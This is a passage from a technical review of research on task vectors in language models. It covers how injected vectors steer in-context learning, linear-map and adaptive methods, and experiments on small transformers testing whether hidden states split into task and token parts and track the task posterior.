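A second test gave the same result in all eight models. Disabling the 10% of heads with the largest estimated influence on the correct answer reduced accuracy far more than disabling a random 10%. Some of that difference follows from how the heads were selected, but disabling random heads had so little effect that θ does seem to act through a minority of heads.

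They then studied how the layers transform θ overall, using a task in which the model labels film reviews "positive" or "negative". For each injection layer, they fitted a single matrix that predicts the change in the final hidden state from the injected vector. They used this matrix to construct a new vector that should promote both labels, and at most layers it worked about as well as the trained one. When vectors are injected early, the matrix mostly rotates them toward the directions of the label words. Vectors injected late already point that way, and the remaining layers mostly stretch them. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift from rotating to stretching happened at around layers 18 to 20 of 32.

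It is surprising that one matrix can replace so many nonlinear layers, but I'd be careful about extending the result to antonyms. If the layers turn θ into the same shift for every review, this shift can rank "positive" and "negative" above all other words, but which of the two ranks higher has to depend on the review. This is enough for a task with two labels. An antonym vector has to produce a different word for each query, and a constant shift at the end of the model could do this only if the query's own hidden state already ranked its antonym above the other candidates.

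The near-linear behavior also shows why accuracy can't identify a unique task vector. Adding any direction that the matrix maps close to zero to θ barely changes the prediction, so two vectors can perform equally well and still point in noticeably different directions.

### Matching the few-shot predictions

Training on correct answers rewards a vector for being right even where the model, given the demonstrations, would have been wrong. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes a standard that is closer to the idea of a summary: the vector should lead to the same predictions as the demonstrations. Its measure of the discrepancy is

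d = average over queries of KL(P with demonstrations ‖ P with vector)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two probability distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. The distributions here cover only the task's labels, and computing d doesn't require knowing the correct labels. In tests of four earlier kinds of vector on four classification tasks and two models, lower discrepancy went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations exceeded 0.6 in absolute value. Since the model is usually right when it has demonstrations, matching the outputs it gives with them more closely should normally raise accuracy.

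Minimizing d directly would require gradual training, so the paper's own method matches hidden states in the final layer instead. Write h₀(x) for that hidden state when the model sees only the query x, and h_S(x) when the demonstrations S come first. The method finds the matrix W that minimizes

sum over queries of ‖h_S(x) − h₀(x) − W h₀(x)‖² + λ‖W‖²

and then uses v(x) = W h₀(x) as the vector for query x. This is ridge regression, in which the second term keeps W small, and a formula gives the solution without any gradient descent. The researchers used 30 demonstrations and 256 unlabelled queries. They also prove that the discrepancy d can't exceed a constant times the square root of the average squared error between the hidden states, so a close match in the final layer guarantees similar predictions.

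Average accuracy over eight classification tasks was as follows:

| Model | Query alone | Best earlier vector | Linear map | Demonstrations in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60.4% | 68.3% | 71.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 59.2% | 70.2% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5% | 70.8% | 75.5% | 82.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2% | 69.8% | 77.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 69.7% | 76.0% | 79.6% | 85.8% |

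Across the five models, the average gain over the best earlier vector is 5.7 percentage points, with a range of 2.9 to 9.2. The abstract gives the gain as 9.2% across eight benchmarks and five models, but that figure is for Llama 2 13B alone.

The linear map's lead also depends on what data the other methods can use. In Llama 3.1 8B, the lead shrank from 4.7 points to 2.9 when every method had the same 256 queries, although the other methods also had the labels and the linear map did not. I2CL, an earlier method, injects averaged attention and MLP outputs at every layer, and its original version tunes the strength of each injection on labelled data. With that tuning, I2CL beat the linear map in both Llama 2 models and lost in the other three models.

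### Vectors that depend on the query

The linear map uses the same matrix W for every query in a task but produces a different vector for each one, which gives up part of the original idea of a task vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, using a fixed vector instead, the average of h_S(x) − h₀(x) over the training queries, gave 55.7% accuracy, below the 63.5% the model reached with no vector. In the same comparison, the linear map reached 75.2%, and a small neural network used in its place reached 77.7%.

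This is evidence against additive separability in the final layer, but the task and query parts of the hidden state could still be separate in the middle of the model, where Hendel and colleagues found that injection works best. If the hidden state were a task part plus a query part, and the demonstrations changed only the task part, then h_S(x) − h₀(x) would be the same for every query and the fixed vector would work perfectly. This clearly fails in the final layer, where the hidden state has to encode the answer, which depends on task and query together, and no layers remain that could combine a fixed vector with the query.

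Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Task Vectors for Large Language Models*, make the vector depend on the query from the start. They argue that a vector from one fixed set of demonstrations will suit some queries badly. In their method, a small language model such as a version of GPT-2 reads the query, and a linear map expands its last hidden state into one vector for each layer of the large model:

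new hidden state in layer ℓ = old hidden state + λ v(ℓ, x)

The number λ sets the strength of the injection. Kang and colleagues train the small model and the linear map on correct answers and leave the large model unchanged. They test the method on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 20 tasks, from factual knowledge to mathematics and safety, and report strong results on these tasks and on others absent from training.

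They also prove that their method can make the same updates to a hidden state as LoRA when both have the same rank (roughly, the number of independent directions available for the update). I think this comparison describes adaptive vectors better than their name does, because the method, like LoRA, teaches a model tasks from labelled data and doesn't extract anything from the large model's response to demonstrations.

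Query-dependent vectors can also leak the answer, which a dummy query prevents. A small model given the query "fast" can compute part of the answer and pass it on in the vector, so high accuracy is then no evidence that the vector encodes a task.

### Cleaning a vector with sparse features

Kharlapenko and colleagues also optimize a vector for its effect, but they restrict it to a sum of directions learned by sparse autoencoders. These networks learn to rewrite a model's hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions, called features, often have a recognizable meaning, so writing a task vector as a short sum of them might reveal what it encodes.

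Simply passing a task vector through the autoencoder didn't work well. In Gemma 1 2B, the result had more than 10 active features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and it lost a noticeable part of the original vector's effect. One likely reason is that a task vector is an average over many prompts, while the autoencoder was trained on individual hidden states.

They therefore adjusted the weight aᵢ of each feature fᵢ to minimize

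prediction loss with the vector a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … injected + λ(|a₁| + |a₂| + …)

The first term measures how poorly the model performs the task on zero-shot prompts, and the second pushes unnecessary weights to zero. In Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, this removed 50 to 80% of the active features while preserving the vector's effect on the loss.

Some of the remaining features are active just before the model has to carry out a task. For example, the antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold", in ordinary text without arrows or demonstrations. In few-shot prompts, about 90% of the activity of such features is on the arrows. Injecting one of these features usually improved one task without affecting unrelated tasks, though related tasks such as translations shared some features.

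There is evidence connecting the cleaned vector to what the model does with real demonstrations, but no comparable evidence for a trained vector. The cleaning procedure selects features by their effect, just as Yang and colleagues select a whole vector, but the features come from a dictionary fitted to the model's normal hidden states, and they are active even when no vector is injected. Kharlapenko and colleagues also found features one layer earlier that respond to the outputs of completed demonstrations, such as "cold" after "hot →". Disabling these earlier features reduced the activity of the matching features at the arrows for most tasks. The connection between the two sets of features was unusually weak for two tasks, naming a person's profession and turning verbs into gerunds.

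### Accuracy and faithfulness

A vector can be good at causing a behavior without faithfully describing what the model represents when it reads demonstrations. *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* provides the clearest example, in an experiment that transfers vectors between models. Fitting the linear map to the few-shot predictions of Qwen-2.5-72B and using it in Qwen-2.5-7B raised the small model's average accuracy to 80.0%, from 73.6% with its own vectors.

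When classifying sentences as subjective or objective, the small model scored 90.2% with the transferred vectors and 76.0% with demonstrations in its prompt, so the vectors must contain more than the small model's own representation of the task. The vectors carried over the large model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. On the question-sorting task, where the large model does worse with demonstrations than the small one, the transfer lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 71.2%.

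A faithful vector should also reproduce the model's mistakes, which the discrepancy d, unlike accuracy, accounts for. Even if the predictions matched perfectly, the model might reach them differently, because a vector injected in the final layer bypasses all the earlier computation. Testing faithfulness therefore requires evidence from ordinary runs, such as whether the direction is present at the arrow when the model reads demonstrations, and whether removing it there harms performance.

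The choice of estimator therefore limits what a test of additivity can show. Training one θ on many queries finds a fixed direction that works well for all of them, even if the model's own task information changes with the query, so the success of θ can't establish that the task part of a hidden state is independent of the token. Averages of real hidden states are often much worse at causing the behavior, but researchers can use them to measure how much the difference between two tasks changes from one token to the next.

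## Does the task separate from the current token once the context is long?

To test whether a hidden state is the sum of a task part and a token part, researchers need many sequences with known tasks, and every task must occur with every token. Ordinary text rarely allows this, so Yan and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on artificial sequences. By the end of the context, the sum describes the hidden states in some middle layers of these models well. In the last layers, it still works for one kind of sequence, but for another it misses about half of what the task and the token determine.

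### The dice, regression and Markov-chain experiments

Each model learns to predict the next token in sequences generated by three tasks. The sequences are not labeled by task, so the model must infer the task from earlier tokens to predict well.

In the dice experiment, each task is a six-sided die with its own face probabilities. The researchers draw these probabilities at random, with every possible set equally likely, and keep the same three dice throughout training. Each sequence consists of 128 rolls of one die. Since rolls don't affect each other, the best prediction for the next roll of a known die is its face probabilities.

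In the regression experiment, a task is a list w of six numerical weights. Inputs and outputs alternate in the sequence. Each input x is a list of six random numbers, and each output is

y = w·x + noise

where w·x multiplies each weight by the matching entry of x and adds up the results. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Each x and each y takes up one position, so a context of 128 positions holds 64 pairs. Yan and colleagues examine the hidden states only at the inputs, where the model has to predict y.

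In the Markov-chain experiment, a task is a table of probabilities for moving between six symbols. The row for the current symbol gives the probability of each possible next symbol. Each sequence is 192 tokens long.

These models are tiny even compared with GPT-J. The dice and Markov models have 6 layers and the regression model has 16. All of them use hidden states of 128 numbers and two attention heads per layer. Training took 10 to 50 minutes on a single graphics card.

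Their contexts are still long enough that, by the last position, a model has seen far more evidence than it needs to identify the task. For two dice drawn at random in this way, each roll raises the log odds in favor of the true die by about 0.83 on average, so around six rolls are usually enough for odds of 99 to 1. The Markov chains are about equally easy to tell apart, and in regression one or two pairs are usually enough.

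### Stability and decoupling

In all three experiments, the probabilities of the next token depend only on the task and the current token, so the earlier tokens matter only as evidence about the task. Once a model has identified the task, it could discard all other information about the earlier tokens without predicting any worse.

Yan and colleagues turn this into a property that they call long-context stability. Let m(task, token) be the average hidden state at position t over all sequences from one task that have a particular token at t. Stability holds in a layer if

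average of ‖h(t) − m(task, token)‖² → 0 as t → ∞

If stability holds, two long sequences from die A that both end in a three have nearly the same final hidden state, whatever the earlier rolls were. A trained model isn't guaranteed to behave this way, since it could keep details of the history that it doesn't need. Stability fails for nested brackets, where the current token isn't enough to predict the next one.

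They use "decoupling" to mean additive separability in long contexts. It requires that, as the context grows, the averages m(task, token) themselves approach the sum of the overall average μ(t), the task vector θ(task) and a token vector ν(token).

θ is the limit of averages over all tokens as the context grows, so it can exist even in a layer where decoupling fails. There, θ averages effects that differ from token to token, and it may not match the effect for any particular token.

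Decoupling implies stability. The averages m(task, token) are at least as close to the hidden states, in average squared distance, as any other function of the task and the token, including the sum. So if the error of the sum goes to zero, the error of the averages does too. Stability doesn't imply decoupling, because it allows the averages to be any table of vectors.

An earlier paper, *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023), by Jiajun Song and Yiqiao Zhong, took a similar approach. Zhong also co-wrote the task-vector paper. The 2023 paper splits hidden states into one part for the position and one for the context, where "context" means a whole sequence. A single context part can't distinguish the task from the other things that vary between sequences, so testing decoupling requires a finer split.

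### Measuring the interaction

Analysis of variance splits the variation in a quantity among its possible sources. Yan and colleagues measure stability by dividing the variation of hidden states around m(task, token) by their total variation. This ratio, the unexplained share, is zero if the task and token completely determine the hidden state.

To measure decoupling, they divide the variation among the averages into a task part, a token part and an interaction. A single coordinate of the hidden state is enough to show how this works. Suppose there are two tasks and two tokens, with these (invented) averages:

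| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Task B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average for the token | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The overall average is 2. Task A's average is 1 above it and task B's is 1 below, so the task effects are +1 and −1. The token effects are +2 and −2. Adding the overall average and the two effects gives the best additive prediction for each cell, which is 5 and 1 for task A, and 3 and −1 for task B. The actual values differ from these predictions by +1, −1, −1 and +1, and these differences are the interaction.

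The size of each part is the sum of its squared effects over the four cells. The task part is 4 × 1² = 4, the token part is 4 × 2² = 16 and the interaction is 4 × 1² = 4. They add up to 24, so the interaction share is 4/24, or 0.17. For a whole hidden state, the sum also runs over all 128 coordinates. Each combination of task and token counts equally, however rare it is.

If the token effects are instead +10 and −10 and everything else stays the same, the averages become 14 and −8 for task A, and 10 and −8 for task B. The token part grows to 400 and the total to 408, so the interaction share falls to 4/408, or 0.01. But task and token are no more separable than before, because the interaction is still as large as the task effect. Switching from task B to task A still adds 4 after token 1 and nothing after token 2, while a fixed task vector would add 2 in both cases.

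A small interaction share therefore does not prove that the task separates from the token. Comparing the interaction with the task effect would be more informative, but Yan and colleagues tabulate only the interaction's share of the total, without showing how the rest divides between task and token.

The same difficulty arises in measurements on real language models. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) applies a two-way test of this kind to the log-probability of a correct answer, with the fact and the task as the two factors. At one checkpoint early in pretraining, the task effect accounted for 84% of the variance, leaving at most 16% for everything else. The task effect's share had dropped to 3% in the final model. The interaction share rose from about 0.04 to 0.10 during the first stage of pretraining and was 0.21 to 0.23 in the post-trained models. Some of that rise could come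 from the shrinking task effect rather than a growing interaction. The interaction was statistically significant at every checkpoint, but with enough data even a negligible interaction would be.

A few coordinates with very high variance can also distort the shares. *Everyone Was Right* (2026) splits the hidden states of language models into parts for a word's class, the individual word and their interaction. It first divides every coordinate by its standard deviation so that those few don't dominate the result. Yan and colleagues' formulas add up the raw squares instead. It is unclear whether this matters in their small models, but anyone repeating the test on a pretrained model would have to deal with it.

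In the regression experiment, the inputs are continuous, so the researchers can't average over all sequences with the same x. They compare two linear fits instead:

additive: h ≈ μ + θ(task) + Bx

full: h ≈ μ + θ(task) + B(task)x

The additive fit uses one matrix B for all three tasks, while the full fit uses a separate matrix for each task. The interaction share is the fraction of the full fit's explained variance that the additive fit does not explain. This version detects only interactions that are linear in x. Any other dependence on x, such as an effect of its length, counts as unexplained.

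### The results by layer

Yan and colleagues applied these measures at the last context position, using 1,024 sequences per task. They number the layers from 0, so layer 5 is the last of six. For dice and Markov chains they found:

| Layer | Dice, unexplained | Dice, interaction | Markov, unexplained | Markov, interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.012 | 0.003 | 0.037 | below 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.071 | 0.004 |
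| 2 | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.019 |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.013 | 0.012 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.420 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.512 |

For regression, they report every second layer from 4 to 14:

| Layer | Unexplained | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.075 | below 0.001 |
| 6 | 0.084 | below 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.061 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.040 |
| 12 | 0.040 | 0.081 |
| 14 | 0.045 | 0.117 |

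The evidence for stability is good. The unexplained share never exceeds 0.084, and it is higher earlier in the context, where there is less evidence about the task.

The evidence for decoupling is more mixed. The interaction between task and token is small in every layer of the dice model, but it grows with depth in the other two, slowly for regression and steeply for Markov chains. The last layer of the Markov model is the clearest case of stability without decoupling. Task and token together account for 99.5% of the variance in its hidden states, but the best sum of a task part and a token part accounts for only about 49%.

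Yan and colleagues also fitted a version of the sum that allows mixtures of task vectors while the task is still uncertain. In the last two Markov layers, the variance it explained leveled off at about 60% and 52%, so more context probably wouldn't improve the fit there.

The low interaction shares in the first Markov layers are not strong evidence for decoupling either, because these layers contain little task information that could interact. Yan and colleagues separately measured how much of the variance the task label explains after accounting for the current token and the model's output. In layers 0 and 1, this works out to less than half a percent of the total variance. The hidden state there mostly reflects the current token, which is enough to make both the unexplained share and the interaction share small.

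The dice model can identify its task sooner because it only has to count how often each face has come up, and a single attention layer can pool that information. Identifying a Markov chain takes more steps because a model has to track which symbol followed which.

### Why the sum fails in the late layers

Yan and colleagues attribute the failure to the last layers having to prepare the prediction of the next token. To test this in the Markov model, they fitted the hidden state as a linear combination of the task label, the current token, and the model's output scores (the numbers it converts into probabilities for the six symbols). They used positions 170 to 189 in 8,192 sequences, after subtracting the average at each position.

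The three together explained 92 to 97% of the variance in every layer. The researchers then measured each one's unique share, meaning the fraction of the variance left over by the other two that it explains:

| Layers | Task | Output scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.03–0.05 | 0.04–0.05 |
| 2 | about 0.70 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.86 |

The task's share peaks at 0.70 to 0.71 in layers 2 and 3. This is a share of the variance that the other two factors leave unexplained, so it amounts to only about 7 to 20% of the total variance. The current token's unique share is about 0.9 up to layer 3 and falls to 0.73 in the last layer.

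The output scores accounted for nearly all of the late interaction between task and token, so Yan and colleagues conclude that the breakdown is only apparent. They attribute it to components in the late layers that serve to predict the next token.

The dice experiment provides a check on this conclusion, although the paper doesn't use it that way. The dice model also has to prepare a prediction in its last layer, yet its interaction share there is only 0.004, so preparing a prediction can't be enough to stop task and token information from adding up separately. The relevant difference seems to be that the correct prediction for a die depends only on which die it is, while for a Markov chain it depends jointly on the chain and the current symbol.

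An extreme example with two symbols shows how far this can go. Suppose chain A repeats the current symbol with probability 0.9, and chain B switches to the other symbol with probability 0.9. The logarithm of the odds that the next symbol is a 1 is then:

| | Current symbol 1 | Current symbol 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain A | +2.2 | −2.2 |
| Chain B | −2.2 | +2.2 |

Every row and every column averages zero, so there is no task effect or token effect, and the prediction is entirely an interaction between task and token. If a hidden state held only this prediction, the task vector would be zero, even for a model that had identified the chain with certainty.

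The chains in the experiment are less extreme, but a rough calculation gives a similar result. Three tasks and six symbols form 18 combinations, which can differ from their overall average in 17 independent ways. Two of these are differences between tasks, five are differences between symbols, and ten are interactions. If all the rows of the three tables are independent random draws, the variation in the correct log-probabilities is spread evenly over the 17 on average. The interaction share of the correct predictions should therefore be about 10/17, or 0.59. The measured share in the last Markov layer is 0.512. For dice, the expected share is zero and the measured share is 0.004.

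The regression model's results agree with this account in direction but less well in size. The correct prediction w·x has no task effect, because it averages zero over inputs for every task. The part of the prediction that comes from the three tasks' average weights is additive, and the rest, about two thirds of the variance for randomly drawn weights, is interaction. The measured interaction share reaches only 0.117 in layer 14, possibly because the prediction is a single number while the input has six, so a hidden state that still contains the input will have a large token part.

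These comparisons support a different reading from that of Yan and colleagues. The correct output scores for a Markov chain already contain an interaction between task and token, so adding them to the fit identifies what the interaction consists of but doesn't show that it is absent. In the earlier example with averages of 6, 0, 2 and 0, suppose a model's output score were +1, −1, −1 and +1 in the four cells. Including that score would make the fit perfect, but switching tasks would still change the coordinate by 4 after one token and by 0 after the other, so a fixed task vector would be just as wrong as before.

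The fit with output scores is still informative, because six scores can reproduce at most six of the ten independent interaction patterns and so could have failed to account for the late layers. Their success is good evidence that the interaction mostly encodes the model's prediction, not some other joint code for task and token. The evidence is weaker in the last layer, where some agreement is automatic because the model computes the scores directly from that layer's hidden state.

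### How later layers can turn a sum into a prediction

If the prediction depends on task and token jointly, a hidden state that keeps them separate can't yet contain the prediction, so a later layer has to combine them. Yan and colleagues prove that a very simple mechanism can do this, as part of a larger theorem about how a transformer could predict from task vectors.

Their construction uses an MLP with one hidden unit for every combination of task and token. The unit for task A and symbol 6, for example, computes

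max(0, [1 if the task is A] + [1 if the symbol is 6] − 1)

It can obtain both bracketed numbers from the hidden state by linear operations, provided that no task or token vector is a linear combination of the others. (Centered task vectors sum to zero, so for this step the researchers use vectors without the averages subtracted.) If both conditions hold, the result is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If only one holds, it is 0, and if neither holds, the maximum turns −1 into 0. Exactly one unit is therefore active, and its outgoing weights can write the correct prediction for that combination of task and token into the hidden state.

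Three tasks and six symbols need 18 such units, and the MLPs in these models have 512. The proof shows that a network could work this way, but it doesn't show that training leads to it. Still, it makes the pattern in the Markov model less puzzling. An additive hidden state in the middle of the model is a convenient input for the later layers, and the interaction appears as they use it.

This also explains why averaging should work better in the middle layers than in the last ones. Averaging over tokens keeps the task part of a sum but removes the interaction, which holds much of the task information in the last layers. Yan and colleagues also recommend extracting task vectors from middle layers, which agrees with what Hendel and colleagues found by injection.

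### How much support the middle layers give

Yan and colleagues limit their claims to a band of middle layers. They measure how much of the hidden states' variation lies in the task subspace on held-out sequences, and choose the layers around the maximum. Their later experiments use layers 1 to 4 for dice, 9 to 12 for regression and 2 to 4 for Markov chains. They describe the interaction as small in these bands, which is true for dice and reasonable for regression, where the interaction share is 0.040 in layer 10 and 0.081 in layer 12. It isn't true for the whole Markov band, because the share in layer 4 is 0.420.

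Layer 3 of the Markov model is a borderline case. Its interaction share is 0.125, and Yan and colleagues mention elsewhere that the task and token parts are of comparable size in this layer. If those two parts split the remaining 0.875 evenly, each has a share of about 0.44. The interaction then has a little under 30% of the task part's variance, so it is typically about half as long as the task vector. A fixed task vector would point in roughly the right direction for most symbols, but with a substantial error.

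That leaves layer 2 as the only layer of the Markov model with both a clear task contribution and a small interaction share (0.019). The dice results are cleaner, but dice are a less demanding test. A die's current face does not affect the next roll, so the dice model never has to combine task and token, as a model must for a Markov chain or a prompt for antonyms.

Clustering provides some further evidence that the task part in layer 3 is real and easy to isolate. Yan and colleagues subtracted the effect of the current token from the hidden states, found the main directions of the remaining variation, and sorted the states into three clusters without task labels. Every cluster contained sequences from a single task, and the resulting vectors worked about as well as the averages for each task. Without the subtraction, the clusters were still pure, but the vectors were less accurate because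 the main directions mixed the effects of task and token.

This result also shows that a hidden state can decouple into an exact sum of a task part and a token part even if the two point in overlapping directions. When they overlap, a researcher has to remove the token part before reading off the task. *Everyone Was Right* found such an overlap between a word's class and the individual word in pretrained language models. The overlap was slight, but it was 3.9 to 13.0 times what chance would produce, and this excess grew with the width of the model. In the small artificial network that the paper also studied, the parts became nearly perpendicular once the hidden layer was wide enough, so small models may be a poor guide to overlap in pretrained ones.

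The Markov result also changes with the experimental setup. Yan and colleagues trained another model on chains with eight symbols instead of six, adding 64 rarer tasks to the three main ones. In layer 3, the unexplained share was 0.360 in the middle of the context and still 0.160 at the end, after 192 tokens. The interaction share at the end was 0.254, about twice that of the original model. With two symbols and the same number of rarer tasks, the unexplained share at the end was 0.181 and the interaction share was 0.235.

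The number of symbols and the number of tasks changed together, so it is hard to say which made separation worse. The rarer tasks are a plausible cause. A model that can't memorize every chain would benefit from keeping running counts of symbol pairs, and these counts differ between sequences from the same task. The models may also have needed more training. After 100,000 steps instead of 30,000, the unexplained share in the eight-symbol model fell with context and depth much as it had in the original experiment, but Yan and colleagues don't report whether the interaction also shrank.

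## What does the hidden state hold while the task is still uncertain?

A single roll is not enough to identify which of the three dice produced a sequence. The additive formula gives each hidden state exactly one task vector, so it can't represent this uncertainty. Yan and colleagues propose that until the task is clear, the hidden state holds a weighted average of all the task vectors, with weights close to the probabilities that an ideal observer would give the tasks. In their small transformers, with contexts of 128 to 192 tokens, the weights follow these probabilities, and changing the weights moves the predictions in the expected direction. However, the formula as a whole fits worst at the start of the context, when the task is least certain.

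### Weighted averages and the posterior

The proposal has two parts. The first concerns the form of the hidden state:

h(t) ≈ μ(t) + β₁(t) θ₁ + β₂(t) θ₂ + … + ν(token)

As before, μ(t) is the average hidden state at position t, the θs are the task vectors, and ν depends only on the current token. The weights β depend on the context, are nonnegative, and sum to one.

The second part says what the weights are:

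βₖ(t) ≈ P(task k | tokens up to position t)

The second part is a stronger claim because it requires the weights to match the posterior. A model could satisfy the first part by putting all the weight on the most likely task, or by becoming more certain at a fixed rate regardless of what it reads. When the posterior settles on one task, the formula reduces to the additive one.

The best prediction is also a weighted average. If the probability is 0.7 that die A is being rolled and 0.3 that it is die B, the chance that the next roll is a six is 0.7 times A's chance plus 0.3 times B's. A hidden state that mixes the task vectors with the same weights therefore contains the information later layers use to compute this prediction.

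### An example with two coins

Suppose that there are two tasks, a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and a coin that does so 20% of the time, and that they are equally likely at the outset. Centered task vectors sum to zero, so if the first coin has the vector θ, the second has −θ. When the first coin has probability p, the task part of the hidden state is

pθ + (1 − p)(−θ) = (2p − 1)θ

Each head multiplies the odds in favor of the first coin by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. Only the number of heads minus the number of tails matters:

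| Heads minus tails | Log odds | Posterior for the first coin | Task part | Chance that the next flip is heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.60 θ | 0.68 |
| 2 | 2.77 | 0.94 | 0.88 θ | 0.76 |
| 3 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 0.97 θ | 0.79 |

Evidence adds up in the log odds, which rise by 1.39 with each net head. The corresponding steps in the hidden state shrink from 0.60 to 0.28 to 0.09, so no fixed vector can represent the effect of one more head. The prediction in the last column always equals 0.5 plus 0.3 times the number in front of θ. A later layer could therefore compute the prediction from this hidden state with a linear map, which it couldn't do from the log odds.

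After ten net heads, the task part is only about two millionths short of θ. A model that updated the task part from its previous value would need extreme precision to tell ten net heads from eleven. A transformer can avoid this problem because it can attend to the earlier tokens at every position and recompute the weights.

The model still can't get the weights from attention alone. An attention head computes an average, and 3 heads in 5 coin flips give the same average as 30 heads in 50. But the first sequence has one more head than tails and the second has ten more, so their posteriors are 0.80 and almost exactly 1. The model has to combine the proportion of heads with the length of the context.

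### Reading the weights from a trained model

With task vectors estimated from late positions, Yan and colleagues take a hidden state from any position, subtract μ(t), and find the weights that minimize

‖h(t) − μ(t) − β₁θ₁ − β₂θ₂ − β₃θ₃‖²

among all weights that sum to one. The three centered task vectors are the corners of a triangle in a plane, so this amounts to finding the point of the plane closest to the hidden state. The center of the triangle corresponds to weights of one third each. Points outside the triangle have at least one negative weight, and a second step replaces their weights with the nearest allowed ones. For example, 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.75, 0.25 and 0.

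The exact posterior is easy to compute because the researchers know the three tasks and make them equally likely. For dice, it is

P(die k | rolls) = (product of die k's probabilities for the faces rolled) / (sum of these products over all three dice)

For Markov chains, each task's product includes the probabilities of the observed transitions, and the first symbol gives no information about the chain. For regression, each task's product is proportional to exp(−2S), where S is the sum of the task's squared prediction errors on the pairs completed so far.

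In all three experiments, the weights closely track the posterior as the context grows. They still do without the second step, which forces the weights into the allowed range, so that step doesn't create the match. The procedure also never fits the weights to the posterior. Although the task vectors come from positions where the model is nearly certain of the task, they give weights that approximately match the posterior at uncertain positions too.

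Yan and colleagues use the Hellinger distance to measure how far the weights are from the posterior in layer 3 of the Markov model. This distance is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities with no overlap. The average is 0.11, slightly more than the distance of 0.10 between probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 and probabilities of 1 and 0. At practically every position they tested, the task with the largest weight also had the largest posterior probability.

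These averages may make the evidence look stronger than it is. A handful of tokens is usually enough to identify the task, so at most positions in a 192-token context the posterior for every task is close to 0 or 1. A model that only identified the right task would score well at those positions. The curves at the start of the context are better evidence, because intermediate probabilities are common only there.

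The same caution applies to a test on eight-symbol Markov chains in which the next symbol depends on the last two or three symbols. The average distance from the posterior was about 0.13 for both memory lengths, compared with 0.66 for random weights, but the researchers measured it late in the context. The best match was one layer deeper with three symbols of memory than with two, which they attribute to the extra computation needed to identify such a chain.

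### Where the formula fits poorly

The weights can be accurate even if the formula misses much of the hidden state. Yan and colleagues measure the formula's fit with R², the share of the hidden states' variance it explains. R² is close to 1 in most layers and positions, but it is lower early in the context and in the late layers of the regression and Markov models. In the last two Markov layers, it levels off at 0.60 and 0.52.

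High R² values should also be compared with a baseline. In layer 3 of the Markov model, R² is 0.90 with the real task vectors and 0.58 with random vectors of the same length. The other terms in the formula, chiefly the token part, presumably account for most of that 0.58. The real task vectors explain about three quarters of the variance left unexplained with random vectors.

Yan and colleagues seem to contradict themselves about the last layers. They report that the weights match the posterior even more closely in the last layer of each model than in the middle. But they also write that task vectors from the last layers of the regression and Markov models do not satisfy the additive formula, the weighted average, or posterior alignment.

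The two statements are compatible if one is about the weights and the other is about the whole formula. The weights depend only on where a hidden state falls in the plane of the task vectors, which covers 2 of its 128 dimensions, so the formula can be far off in the other 126 without affecting them. The paper's definition of posterior alignment also requires the formula to hold, and it doesn't hold in the last Markov layers. The posterior can still be read from the hidden state there, but the hidden state is no longer a mixture of task vectors plus a token part.

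### Steering the weights

Tracking the posterior doesn't prove that the model uses these weights. To test this, Yan and colleagues draw new weights at random and write them into the hidden state at each position:

new h(t) = μ(t) + (task vectors mixed with the new weights) + (the part of h(t) − μ(t) perpendicular to their plane)

The remaining layers then run as usual. If they read the weights, the output should match the prediction that an ideal observer with those weights would make. Without steering, the model predicts from the weights it inferred itself, which gives a baseline for the error:

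| Experiment | Measure of error | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | KL divergence | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Markov chains | KL divergence | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Regression | Root mean squared error | 2.8 | 1.1 |

Steering removes about three quarters of the error for dice and Markov chains and about 60% for regression. This is good evidence that the later layers use the plane, though steering is far from controlling the output completely. In regression, the correct outputs have a standard deviation of around 2.5 when tasks are drawn at random, so an error of 1.1 is still large. The part of the hidden state that steering doesn't change may also contain information about the real task.

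The steered model's output varies with the mixture of task weights, so the later layers do not simply predict as if the likeliest task were certain. Yan and colleagues compare steering with an ideal version of that rule, computed from the true task probabilities without the model. The rule does well near the corners of the triangle, where one task has nearly all the weight, and increasingly badly toward the center. The steered model's error is low across the whole triangle.

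In the paper, steering the Markov model to the mixture reduces the error from 0.233 to 0.062. Steering it to the corner of the most likely task reduces the error to 0.092, so about four fifths of the improvement comes from getting the most likely task right and the rest from the exact weights.

It is also possible that any three vectors in the same plane would do. To check, the researchers repeated the Markov test in layer 3 with vectors that span the same plane but stand for the wrong tasks:

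| Vectors used for steering | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Task vectors | 0.062 |
| Task vectors rotated by 30° | 0.075 |
| Task vectors rotated by 60° | 0.112 |
| Two task vectors swapped | 0.143 |
| All three assigned to the wrong task | 0.198 |
| No steering | 0.233 |

Twelve random rotations gave an average of 0.143, so the model's responses depend on which corner is assigned to which task, not only on the plane. But even the completely wrong assignment does slightly better than no steering. One likely reason is that the model is nearly certain of the real task through most of the context, and any mixture makes its predictions less extreme. Some of the drop from 0.233 to 0.062 may come from this effect.

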